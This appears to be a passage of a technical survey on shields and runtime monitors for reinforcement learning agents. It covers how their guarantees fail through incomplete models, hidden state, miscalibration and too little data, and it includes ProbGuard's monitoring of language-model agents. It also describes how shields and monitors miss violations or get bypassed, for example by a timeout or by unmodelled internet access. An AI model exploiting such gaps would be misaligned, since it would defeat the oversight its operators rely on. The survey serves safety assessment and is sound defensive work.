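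RECREG earned more reward than the risk-budget shield in all four tasks where both methods had the exact probabilities. In a grid world with bombs, for example, it earned 26.3, compared with 19.0 for the risk-budget shield. This is probably because the risk-budget agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act.

### Learned risk estimates and guarantees in the limit

RECREG has two modes for unknown probabilities. The model-based mode estimates the transition probabilities from counts and computes the risk from them. The model-free mode learns the risk directly. Let Qₕ(s, a) be the estimated probability of a violation within h steps if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup policy then takes over. Whenever the agent takes a and arrives in s′, the program moves Qₕ(s, a) a little way towards

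1 if s′ is a violation, and Qₕ₋₁(s′, b) otherwise,

where b is the backup policy's action in s′. The shield compares the estimate for a sufficiently long horizon H with the step limit. "Sufficiently long" means that any action whose eventual risk reaches the limit already does so within H steps. The theorems assume that such a horizon exists, and the engineer has to choose it.

The convergence theorem covers both modes. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the update size shrinks at a suitable rate, the risk estimates converge to the true values with probability 1. The agent's policy converges to the best one that the step limits permit, and the deployed policy meets the safety requirement. This guarantee holds only in the limit. The shield eventually stops making mistakes, but the theorem gives no way to tell when it has stopped or how many accidents will happen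 before then.

Suppose the robot's step limit is 0.001. The fast lane's true risk is 0.002, so the shield should block it. The estimate is the share of fast moves that have ended in a fall, and it converges to 0.002. After 1,000 fast moves, however, there is still a 41% chance that the estimate is at or below 0.001 and the shield permits the lane. The chance is 7% after 5,000 moves and 0.4% after 11,500. The operator can't calculate these percentages without already knowing the true risk. A Clopper-Pearson bound, in contrast, gives a guarantee at a finite time, because it holds with its stated confidence for the number of moves the operator has recorded.

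The condition for convergence also conflicts with shielding, because it requires the agent to keep trying the dangerous actions that a correct shield blocks. If an action has a 0.002 chance of causing a fall, an agent that keeps trying it forever will fall infinitely many times.

The model-based mode has a finite-time theorem. For the robot, the formula in the theorem's proof requires about 630 million trials of each action in each state, given a step limit of 0.001, a margin of 0.0005 and 95% confidence in the estimated model. The number is this large partly because the formula counts all 102 states as possible outcomes of every move, although each move has at most two. An engineer who knows the transition graph would need far fewer trials with interval methods.

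Goodall and Belardinelli ran each method ten times on nine combinations of environment and requirement. The table gives the share of safe episodes at the end of training, then the reward, for four of these combinations. The last column's results, which the paper labels only "RECREG", are evidently from the model-free mode.

| Task | Required safety | No shield | Constrained policy optimisation | RECREG, model-based | RECREG, model-free |
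|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 0%; −0.02 | 95.7%; −23.2 | 98.5%; −22.9 | 96.1%; −21.7 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 36.8%; 0.30 | 98.2%; 0 | 99.8%; 1.00 | 99.8%; 1.00 |
| Grid world with bombs | 99% | 0%; 32.7 | 97.8%; 20.9 | 98.6%; 18.5 | 98.0%; 21.4 |
| Pac-Man | 99% | 39.6%; 0.99 | 97.3%; 0.49 | 98.4%; 0.06 | 89.4%; 0.91 |

The researchers conclude that RECREG meets the requirement in almost all cases, but on average each of the two learning modes fell short of the required level in four of the nine combinations, sometimes narrowly. In Pac-Man, RECREG with exact probabilities was safe in 99.7% of episodes and earned 0.995. The model-free mode was safe in only 89.4%, so its risk estimates were still not accurate enough at the end of training.

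### RECREG with a neural world model

For image-based tasks, RECREG uses DreamerV3 to generate rollouts that start with the proposed action and continue with the backup policy. Goodall and Belardinelli claim safety guarantees for this version "under correct model calibration", which requires the world model's probabilities to be close to the true ones. Their earlier method makes the same assumption, and training cannot confirm it in either case.

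The experiments would not satisfy the theorems even with an accurate world model. With the stated margin and failure probability, both 0.01, the formula requires about 106,000 rollouts, but the experiments used 512. The shield accepts an action if at most five of the 512 rollouts are unsafe, so an action with a 2% risk, twice the 1% step limit, passes about 6% of the time. The step limit also stays at 1% for the whole episode. In Seaquest, where an episode can last 27,000 steps, the limits add up to 270, which is not a meaningful bound on a probability because it exceeds 1.

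In Seaquest, the benefit depended on the requirement. The table gives violations in units of 0.0001, then reward, averaged over five training runs. The first requirement is to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and avoid being hit. The second is to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

| Method | First requirement | Second requirement |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no shield | 5.3; 2,440 | 17.9; 2,440 |
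| DreamerV3, Lagrangian penalty | 9.8; 706 | 1.9; 580 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 23.9; 543 | 22.0; 342 |
| Approximate model-based shielding | 4.2; 2,350 | 2.0; 2,480 |
| RECREG | 4.4; 3,140 | 2.5; 2,700 |

RECREG had the highest average reward, but the standard errors were between about 300 and 500 points, so its lead over the older shield is uncertain. The older shield had slightly fewer violations under both requirements. For the first requirement, even the unshielded agent did almost as well, because following the rule is also a good way to play the game.

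In the simplest Safety Gym task, RECREG cut the violation rate from 0.056 to 0.005, while reward fell from 22.2 to 17.3. An agent with a Lagrangian penalty had a violation rate of 0.011 and a reward of 19.1. If these rates are per step, the RECREG agent still averaged about five violations per 1,000-step episode. Unless nearly all of these violations occurred in a few episodes, the risk of a violation in an episode is far above the 1% to 5% limits in the small environments.

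## Handling hidden state, incomplete models and changing environments

Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem for neural world models requires a latent state that retains all information from the history that is relevant to what happens next. Methods that count transitions need the same condition, because they treat every attempt at an action in a given state as a draw from the same distribution. If the shield's state omits something relevant, such as water on the floor, the draws come from several distributions. A large dataset can then produce a narrow interval that is wrong for the agent under the shield.

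### When two real states look the same

Suppose a robot's fast move ends in a fall with probability 0.001 on a dry floor and 0.011 on a wet one. The shield's state includes the robot's position but not whether the floor is wet. Two real states therefore share one state in the model, which researchers call state aliasing.

The operator tests the fast lane 11,500 times, a tenth of them on a wet floor. The average chance of a fall is 0.9 · 0.001 + 0.1 · 0.011 = 0.002, and the operator sees 23 falls. These counts are the same as in the earlier example, so the upper bound is again 0.003, and a risk-budget shield with a limit of 10% allows 35 fast moves per run.

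The agent then learns that the fast lane gives the highest reward right after cleaning, when the aisles are empty and the floor is wet. The empty aisles are enough of a cue, so the agent doesn't need to detect the water. The table gives the true risk of 35 fast moves for different probabilities that each move happens on a wet floor.

| Chance that a fast move is on a wet floor | Chance of a fall per fast move | Risk of 35 fast moves |
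|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001 | 3.4% |
| 10%, as in the tests | 0.002 | 6.8% |
| 50% | 0.006 | 19.0% |
| 100% | 0.011 | 32.1% |

The floor has not changed since the tests, and the interval is correct for the test data. It is wrong for the agent because the agent makes a different share of its fast moves on wet floors. More data of the same kind makes the agent less safe, because the upper bound drops and the shield permits more fast moves. With 115,000 test moves and 230 falls, the bound drops to 0.0023 and the shield permits 46 fast moves. An agent that makes all 46 on a wet floor falls in 40% of runs.

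Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula. When an agent tries action a in an abstract state, the measured frequency of a next state approaches

Σ ω(s, a) · P(next state | s, a),

where the sum runs over the real states s that share the abstract state, and ω(s, a) is the fraction of the tries that took place in s. The weights ω depend on the policy that collected the data. A new policy can have different weights in the same environment.

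Starre and colleagues also show that the samples may depend on each other, so the usual confidence intervals can fail even for the policy that collected the data. Suppose the operator spreads the 11,500 test moves over ten days, and each day has a 10% chance of being wet throughout. There is a 35% chance that all ten days are dry. In that case, the expected number of falls is about 12 instead of 23. With 12 falls, the upper bound is 0.0018, which is below even the long-run average of 0.002.

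Their solution replaces the usual inequalities with a martingale inequality, which allows each outcome's probability to depend on all earlier events. With enough data, the measured frequency is then close to the weighted average above. To guarantee good performance for a new policy, they must also assume that merged states have nearly equal transition probabilities. For the robot, the two probabilities of a fall differ by 0.01, which is five times the weighted average.

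If the robot can sense water, the engineer can add wetness to the state. With exact probabilities, the shield then permits all 100 fast moves on a floor that stays dry and nine on a floor that stays wet. If only the operator can detect water, and only during the tests, the operator can estimate the probabilities for wet and dry floors separately and give the shield an interval that covers both. The robust shield's proof still holds because the proof allows probabilities to vary within their intervals, but the shield permits only nine fast moves even when the floor is dry.

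Neither repair is possible if nobody has thought of water. Clustered falls can be a sign of a hidden variable, but evenly spread falls don't rule one out.

### Tracking every state the system may be in

Sometimes the engineer knows which variables matter, but the agent can't observe them all. The standard model for this case is a partially observable MDP, which adds a list of observations and the probability of each one in every state. Carr and colleagues build a classical shield for it by keeping a set B of all the states the system may be in. After action a and observation z, the new set is

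B′ = {s′ : some s in B can lead to s′ under a, and z is possible in s′}.

The shield allows an action only if the agent can still stay safe from every set that may result.

Suppose a robot drives along a row of cells towards a pit in cell 7. Each forward move takes it one cell, or two if it slips, and its sensor only detects whether it has fallen. After one forward move from cell 3, the set of cells it could be in is {4, 5}. A second move would make the set {5, 6, 7}, which includes the pit, so the shield makes the robot stay where it is. The robot may well be in cell 4, where another move would be safe, but the shield has to block the move because the robot could also be in cell 5.

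As in the fully observable case, neither the update nor the safety check uses probabilities, but the model must contain every real transition. In one sentence of their paper, Carr and colleagues reverse this condition, requiring every transition in the model to exist in reality, though their formal definition is correct. A shield built on the reversed condition could leave out a real route into the pit.

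The engineer must also know every state in which a run can start and every observation each state can produce. Suppose cell 5 has a floor marker, and the model assumes the robot's camera always detects it. The robot slips into cell 5, but dirt on the lens hides the marker. The update removes cell 5 from the set and leaves {4}, so the shield permits another forward move, which can take the robot into the pit. If the model allowed for missed markers, the set would still be {4, 5} and the shield would block the move. An observation that fits no state in the model empties the set. This proves the model wrong, so the system should hand over to a backup policy.

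A model can omit non-physical transitions as well as physical ones. For example, if engineers believe a test environment is closed but it has live internet access, their model lacks every transition through which the agent can affect outside systems.

Tracking sets of states takes a lot of computation because a model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets, which is more than a million for 20 states. Carr and colleagues avoided listing them by using a solver for logical formulas, and computed shields within minutes for models with hundreds to thousands of states. Averaged over six simulated tasks, one learning algorithm had 3,153 violations in 5,000 training episodes without a shield and none with one. The experimenters supplied the correct graph, so the theorem predicts zero violations with the shield. Agents that received the set B as an extra input but had no shield still made unsafe choices,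 because an agent can know the possible current states without knowing where its next action may lead.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces the computation by dividing the state space into parts and computing a shield for each. Each part includes the states just across its border, so its shield can account for the agent moving into another part. The paper reports shields for environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could handle. The engineer still has to supply the complete transition graph.

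### Inferring a hidden parameter during operation

A shield that allows for every possible floor is strict on all of them. If a hidden parameter such as friction affects every move, the shield can instead estimate it from the robot's recent movements. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, do this with a function encoder, which predicts the next state as

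b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a).

The functions g are neural networks trained in advance on data from many different environments. During operation only the coefficients b change, and the program fits them to recent transitions by least squares. The fit is fast enough to repeat while the robot is moving, but it works only if a weighted sum of the learned functions can describe how the robot moves on the new floor.

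The shield then makes the following check at each step:

1. If the robot is far enough from every hazard that no single step could reach one, accept the agent's action.

2. Otherwise, draw several candidate actions from the agent's policy and predict the next state for each.

3. Give each candidate the score ν − 2LΓₜ. Here ν is the predicted safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest hazard, L limits how quickly this margin can change with the state, and Γₜ is the current error bound.

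4. Choose at random among the highest-scoring candidates with positive scores. If there are none, take the candidate with the highest score.

The factor 2 allows for errors in the predicted positions of both the robot and the hazards. With L = 1, a predicted distance of 12 cm and an error bound of 4 cm, the score is 4 and the action passes. If the floor becomes slippery and the bound grows to 7 cm, the score is −2 and the action fails.

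The bound Γₜ comes from adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the bound after it fails and narrows it while it holds. The theorem assumes that the prediction error is at most Γₜ with probability at least 1 − α at every step. It concludes that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

α + u(1 − α),

where u accounts for steps on which the shield fails to select a safe action. The experiments use α = 0.02. If u is 0.05, the bound is 6.9%. But the theorem states only that some u between 0 and 1 exists, and with u = 1 the bound is 100%, which is true of any controller. To get a useful number, an engineer has to show separately that safe actions are almost always available and that the shield finds them.

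An agent can also have a low share of unsafe steps but a high risk of a violation in each run. For example, a robot that falls into a pit on the last move of every 100-move run commits a violation on only 1% of its moves, so it meets a 2% limit on unsafe steps.

The premise about Γₜ is the theorem's weakest point. Kwon and colleagues explicitly assume in their proof sketch that the adaptive procedure stays calibrated. Calibration is hardest to maintain just after a parameter changes, when the coefficients still describe the old floor and the bound reflects old errors. The shield makes it harder still by favoring candidate actions whose margin the model overestimates.

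Kwon and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots with four tasks each, drawing gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia at random for each episode. The test episodes used values outside the training range and had more obstacles. The shield combined with a training penalty for unsafe actions balanced reward and safety better than the six other methods, even though those methods received the true parameters and this one had to infer them. Each method had only three training runs.

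These experiments test whether the shield can identify a new environment. The parameters don't appear to change during an episode, so the experiments don't show how well the shield works if, for example, a floor becomes slippery halfway through a run. The function encoder also needed a million steps of data from an already trained policy. On a physical robot, someone would have to collect those data before this shield could be built.

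### Coverage over time and coverage at each step

Adaptive conformal inference has a guarantee that holds however the environment changes, but it concerns the average over time. Let mₜ be the miss rate that the error bound aims for at step t. The program sets the bound from past errors so that a share mₜ of them would have exceeded it, then updates

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

where α is the target miss rate, γ is a small step size, and eₜ is 1 if the new error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. After a miss, mₜ falls and the bound widens. If mₜ falls below zero, the program uses the largest possible bound, which cannot fail.

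Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average miss rate = α + (m₁ − m_T₊₁) / (γT).

Since mₜ stays close to the range from 0 to 1, the last term shrinks to zero as T grows. This follows from arithmetic alone, without assuming exchangeability. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and m₁ = 0.1, the miss rate is at most 20.9% over 100 steps and 10.1% over 10,000.

The formula doesn't restrict when the misses happen. If a tenth of the floor is icy and the bound fails on every icy step but nowhere else, the miss rate is exactly 10%, yet the bound is useless on ice, where the robot needs it. In the same setting, a sudden change can cause 12 misses in a row before the bound reaches its maximum.

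Average coverage can be enough for a theorem about the average share of unsafe steps, like that of Kwon and colleagues, because a violation occurs only if coverage fails or no safe action is available. Limiting the probability of any violation during a run requires more than average coverage, because a single coverage failure at the edge of a pit may cause a violation.

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, address another weakness, which is that the standard update treats a near miss and a catastrophe alike. They replace eₜ with

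Lₜ = eₜ · (1 + βcₜ),

where cₜ is the cost of the violation, between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the cost counts. With β = 4 and violations of the highest cost, the bound in the example reaches its maximum after 3 misses instead of 12. It then stays there for about 47 steps, since mₜ recovers by only 0.001 per step.

The controller requires each action's predicted safety value to be at least as large as the error bound, so a violation can occur only if the bound has failed. This limits the long-run share of steps with a violation to at most α and the long-run average cost to at most α/β. With α = 0.1 and β = 4, these limits are 10% and 0.025.

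Both results depend on the feasibility assumption that some action passes the check in every state the system can reach, even when the error bound is at its maximum. This includes states outside the safe set, which the system may enter after a miss. Wu and colleagues expect a recovery policy such as emergency braking or hovering to provide this action. For a physical robot, this assumption is as demanding as the backup policy and invariant set in the Gaussian process method, because the engineer must show in advance that recovery works under the worst possible prediction error.

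They tested the method on four small control problems in which better task performance pulls the system towards unsafe states. The table gives results for one of them, a car in a valley, over 10,000 steps. Each cell gives the share of steps with a violation, then the average cost.

| Target α | Standard adaptive method | Cost-aware method |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.4%; 0.0208 | 4.9%; 0.0041 |
| 10% | 6.0%; 0.0038 | 1.5%; 0.0008 |
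| 1% | 0.9%; 0.0002 | 0.3%; 0.00007 |

Both methods stay well within their targets, and the cost-aware version has far fewer violations. At the 10% target, it loses about 7% of task performance. Even with the strictest target, it averages about 30 violations in 10,000 steps. That may be acceptable for a room that sometimes gets too warm, since the system can recover and the average is meaningful in practice, but it is not acceptable for a robot beside a pit, because the first violation ends the run.

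### Predicting the risk of language-model agents

A language-model agent's next action can depend on its instructions, everything it has read and every earlier step, so any small set of states will omit much of what determines its behavior. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) nevertheless predicts the agent's risk from a small model. A domain expert chooses a few true-or-false conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of true and false values becomes one symbolic state. ProbGuard records runs of the agent and counts how often one symbolic state follows another. The result is a Markov chain, which has transition probabilities but no actions.

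The expert also lists the transitions that make sense, and the program smooths its estimates by adding one imaginary observation to each. During operation, a model checker computes the probability of staying safe from the current state. If that probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The second mode is not a shield, because the agent can continue after the warning.

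Wang and Wei tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024.

| Monitoring | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevents most accidents but also keeps it from doing most of its work. Warnings preserve 80% of the completed tasks and prevent about two-thirds of the unsafe runs, but one run in seven is still unsafe.

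They also tested the monitor on a self-driving system that does not use a language model. It gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios, in one case 38.66 seconds ahead. That warning used θ = 0.7, at which the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run, so its alarms did not distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones. At θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, but the warnings came only 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, and less than a second ahead in three scenarios. Computing a prediction takes about 0.1 seconds, so the shortest warning would arrive too late.

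Under *ProbGuard*'s theorem, the predicted probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ, given enough traces. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the household models need 530 to about 100,000 traces. The driving models need 185 to 1,016, but only if the program drops the smoothing and treats transitions absent from the traces as impossible. The experiments used 30 traces per task or scenario, so the guarantee does not apply to the models tested, as Wang and Wei acknowledge. Even if all 30 traces of a task were safe, counting them directly would show only that fewer than 9.5% of runs are unsafe, with 95% confidence.

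Collecting more traces would not extend the claim to a different agent. The chain describes the agent and its environment together, so a new language model, prompt or mix of tasks can change every transition probability. The monitor's warnings can also change them. The program learns the chain from traces recorded before deployment and does not update it, so after the first warning the agent may be working from a prompt that those traces don't cover.

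The theorem also does not cover errors caused by a poor choice of states. One of *ProbGuard*'s rules forbids the agent from leaving the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The symbolic state records whether the ten minutes have passed, but not how much time is left. An agent that left one minute ago therefore gets the same predicted risk as one that left nine minutes ago, which is the same problem as in the wet-floor example. For traffic rules with a deadline, Wang and Wei avoid this by adding a countdown to the state, which would also work for the stove. A language-model agent's intentions and its reading of the instructions are much harder to turn into state variables.

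### Whether an adequate world model can be had

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes safety proofs for AI systems in general, based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Researchers disagree about whether an adequate world model can be built. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists such models as a research goal but notes that they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic and cites methods that learn world models with a measurable abstraction error. However, if that error is an average over the states one policy visited, it can be low even when the model is badly wrong in states that policy rarely or never reached. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) argues that predictive accuracy alone cannot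 establish safety, since errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

Language models could write world models for situations too varied to model by hand. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict check for internal consistency, but only 28 of those matched the reference model exactly. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because a model that merely divides the states differently also counts as a mismatch. Omissions matter more than additions for a shield, and the generated models reproduced on average only 31% to 56% of the reference structure over the first three moves, depending on the language model.

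## Checking whether a guarantee applies to a real system

A formal model can be free of contradictions and still omit much of what it is supposed to describe, as the game models generated by language models did. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that a safety proof covers the real system only to the extent that its model is adequate. An assessor therefore has to establish what a safety theorem proves, its premises, and the evidence for each premise.

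### Writing out the claim

"This shield is 95% safe" could mean that 5% of runs fail, that each action carries a risk of at most 5%, or that the data are misleading with a probability of 5%. The first step is to replace such a phrase with answers to six questions:

- *Requirement.* Which states or sequences of events count as a violation?
- *Horizon.* How many steps does the claim cover, and how many will the system take?
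- *Risk.* Does the limit apply to a whole run, to each action, or to the long-run share of unsafe steps?
- *Confidence.* How likely is the procedure to produce a wrong model?
- *Period.* Does the claim cover training, the finished policy, or both? Brorholt and colleagues treat these as two separate research questions.
- *Scope.* Does the claim cover any agent or one fixed policy, and does it concern the real environment or a simulator?

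The second step is to list the premises and mark each one as proved, tested or assumed. A premise is proved if it follows mathematically from the construction. It is tested if data could have contradicted it and the assessor knows how large an error the data could have missed. Any other premise counts as assumed, however plausible.

A proof about an algorithm doesn't automatically cover the program that implements it. For example, the theorem for RECREG's neural version requires about 106,000 rollouts per check, while the program used 512. The assessor should compare the settings in the code with those in the theorem, and find out what the program does when no action passes the check.

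| Premise | How it fails | What the logs show | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model contains every real transition | Nobody modelled a slip | A transition that the model excludes, possibly the accident itself | Compare every transition with the model; review the physics |
| The true probabilities lie in the intervals | The floor is more slippery than during the tests | Too many falls over many moves, but nothing unusual in any single move | A statistical monitor; new measurements |
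| The state includes everything relevant | The model ignores water | Falls cluster by day, place or policy, if they cluster at all | Compare frequencies across days, places and policies |
| The sensors report the true state | Dirt covers a camera | Often nothing, unless a second sensor disagrees | An independent sensor |
| The labels mark every bad state | Nobody marked the fire door | Nothing, because the run looks normal | Inspection by someone who knows the site |
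| Every action passes through the shield | Exploration or a timeout bypasses it | Executed commands differ from approved ones | Compare the two command logs |
| The shield limits total risk | It applies a threshold to each action | Runs with many risky actions, all of them approved | Calculate the risk of the worst policy it allows |
| The backup policy works | Brakes grip badly on a wet floor | Very little, because takeovers are rare | Trigger takeovers deliberately |

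Missing labels and many sensor faults leave no trace in the logs, so no analysis of the logs can rule them out.

### Comparing each transition with the model

A program can check some of these premises while the system operates. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses two such checks in a method called justified speculative control. The method starts from a verified model that combines a controller's decisions with equations of motion. A tool called ModelPlex derives two monitors from this model and proofs that they are correct.

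The controller monitor acts as the shield by checking whether the verified model permits the proposed action in the current state. The model monitor runs after the action and checks whether the model could have produced the new state. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second. The model predicts a speed of 10.2 metres per second and a distance of 1.01 metres. If the car is still travelling at 10 metres per second, the model monitor reports a mismatch.

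At each step, the program uses the model monitor to check the last transition. If the transition fits the model, the agent may choose only among the actions that the controller monitor permits. By the theorem, the agent never violates the safety requirement if the model of the environment is accurate. ModelPlex monitors may raise false alarms, but an execution that passes them is safe.

A real speed sensor would rarely report exactly 10.2, so a practical monitor has to allow for measurement error. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose state the software cannot fully observe.

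Some shields check actions with a controller monitor but never check the model, so they keep approving actions according to the old model, however wrong it has become. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the pair of monitors as a difference between the 2018 method and its own.

Fulton and Platzer tested their method on simulated cruise control, where a car must follow another without hitting it. They ran each learned policy from about 12,800 starting states. With an accurate model, the policies learned under the monitors never crashed, while those learned without monitors crashed from more than 10,000 of the starting states. But the monitored policies lost track of the car ahead in over 96% of cases, so they were not very useful.

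### What the agent may do after a mismatch

In the 2018 method, the agent may choose any action after a mismatch, including those that the controller monitor would block. The method allows this because the mismatch shows that the model is wrong, so its predictions about which actions are safe are no longer very reliable. But a robot beside a pit can then take any action when the least is known about the floor.

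In a second experiment, the simulator moved the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5%, a disturbance the model did not allow for. The number of starting states that led to a crash was between three and seven for the monitored policies and more than 10,500 for the unmonitored ones. A variant that rewarded the agent for returning to states the model describes did slightly better, crashing from 34 starting states instead of 41 when the disturbance had a probability of 50%. These results are encouraging, but no theorem covers them. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) states that no earlier method gives formal guarantees once the modelling assumptions fail.

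Their 2019 method handles a mismatch by using several verified models, which the engineer supplies. For instance, an obstacle might stand still in one model, move in a straight line in another and circle in a third. The agent takes only actions that are safe in all of them. When an observed transition contradicts a model, the program discards that model, which loosens the restrictions. In an active version, the agent favors safe actions whose outcomes will tell the models apart. The theorem guarantees safety if one of the models is accurate. In a cruise-control task where the car's response to its controls varied between episodes, this method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while the 2018 method had 204.

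If none of the models is accurate, the program may discard them all. The published algorithm then permits every action, because with no models left, every action trivially counts as safe in all of them. The classical shield's paradise state has the same problem. An engineer has to add a rule that hands control to a backup policy when the set of models is empty.

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that detects violated assumptions during operation and uses logic-based learning to repair its specification. The repaired assumptions fit what the system has observed so far, but later observations may violate them too.

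When an assumption fails, the simplest response for a robot that can stop is to brake, provided that braking still works without that assumption. It might not on a wet floor, so the engineer should measure the stopping distance there before relying on braking.

### Detecting a wrong probability

The model of the two-lane robot allows for falls in the fast lane, so only an unusually high number of falls can show that the model's fall probability is wrong. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) build monitors for interval models by letting a program bet against the model.

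Suppose that, according to the model, each fast move has at most a 0.003 chance of causing a fall. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on every fast move. One possible bet multiplies the wealth by 3.67 after a fall and by 0.992 after a safe move. If the model is right, this bet cannot increase the wealth on average, because 0.003 · 3.67 + 0.997 · 0.992 is about 1. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1/20, even if it runs forever. Three falls within the first 115 fast moves would trigger the alarm.

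Kurečka and colleagues prove that, for interval models, any monitor with a valid false-alarm limit has a betting counterpart that raises the alarm at least as early. The time to the alarm depends on how wrong the model is. The table uses their approximation of this time, which divides ln 20 by the average growth of the logarithm of the wealth. The approximation assumes the best possible bet, which requires knowing the true probability, so a real monitor takes longer.

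| True chance of a fall per fast move | Fast moves before the alarm | Falls before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 19,800 | 79 |
| 0.006 | 2,600 | 15 |
| 0.011, the wet floor | 470 | 5 |
| 0.03 | 70 | 2 |

How quickly a monitor detects an error in the model also depends on the information it uses. Kurečka and colleagues simulated an agent on a line of 13 cells, with a wind that the model left out. An ideal monitor, given the wind in advance, needed about 130 steps to detect it. A monitor that learned every transition separately took about 2,100, because it had to learn the wind's effect separately in each cell. One that used the agent's coordinates took about 350. A monitor that compared only the predicted probabilities with the outcomes took about 1,200 steps when the agent mostly moved left. When the agent moved left and right equally often, this monitor could not detect the wind because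 the errors cancelled out.

On a larger set of benchmarks, the new monitor missed 5.0% of the 10,000-step runs in which an ideal monitor raised an alarm, while the two older types missed 15.8% and 21.5%.

In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) present a monitor that reports a running interval for how well the model has predicted the system so far, rather than raising an alarm. They stress that this interval is little guide to future performance without further assumptions. An average score also changes very little when the model misjudges the chance of a rare accident. On the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, a model that puts the chance of a fall at 0.002 when it is really 0.011 scores only 0.00016 worse than a perfect model. Their weighted version lets the engineer give dangerous transitions more influence on the score.

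A monitor can also test the safety argument directly. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a function's expected value falls by a stated amount at each step, or at least does not rise too much, as the safety proof requires. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies the same kind of sequential test to learned certificates. A single transition can reveal a violation in a deterministic system, but detecting one in a random system may take thousands. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened the heating of a simulated building by 12%, their best monitor detected the problem in all 50 runs, with a median delay of 732 observations. In another task, with a 5% weaker controller, the condition failed at every step, yet each of the three monitors raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs.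 Giacobbe and colleagues leave the design of shields that respond to the alarms to future work.

The 5% level therefore limits false alarms but not missed errors. An assessor should ask how large an error the monitor would probably have detected so far. After 1,000 fast moves without an alarm, a true chance of 0.03 is very unlikely, but 0.004 is plausible.

### When the alarm comes after the accident

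Every monitor described here checks a transition only after it has happened. If the first transition missing from the model drops the robot into the pit, the monitor detects the mismatch only after the robot has fallen. Fulton and Platzer attribute all the crashes in their second experiment to the disturbances they injected. The monitor for the robot's fast lane has a similar problem because it uses falls as its evidence.

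One remedy is to monitor harmless events with the same cause. Suppose that under the model the robot slides more than 3 cm on at most 10% of moves, but on a wet floor it does so on 30%. A well-chosen bet on slides then raises an alarm after about 20 moves instead of 470. Twenty fast moves on the wet floor would still carry a 20% risk of a fall, twice the operator's limit for a whole run. But if the robot slides just as often in the slow lane, the shield can make it start there and collect the evidence without risking a fall.

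The other remedy is for the shield to keep the robot far enough from the pit that one unmodelled slide cannot carry it in. The first mismatch is then a warning. The engineer has to assume a maximum length for a slide, which is weaker than assuming a complete model. Neither remedy helps when the first deviation is itself an accident, such as a floor panel giving way.

### Testing the shielded system as a whole

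An end-to-end test runs the agent, shield, sensors and machine together and counts violations. It needs no model, so it can expose errors in any premise of the guarantee, including a wrong label if the observers know what to look for.

Suppose n independent runs contain no violation. If the true risk per run is r, this happens with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

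r ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on the risk per run |
|---|---|
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 45 | 6.4% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, consider it intractable to establish the safety of modern autonomous systems by testing alone, and the last row shows why. Testing is practical for limits of a few per cent, but for much stricter limits the case for safety has to rest mostly on reasoning about the system.

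The bound holds only if the runs last as long as real ones and cover the conditions of actual use, and if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance and counts every test. A robot with a 6.4% risk per run has a 5% chance of passing a 45-run test, but if its operator runs the test ten times, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once.

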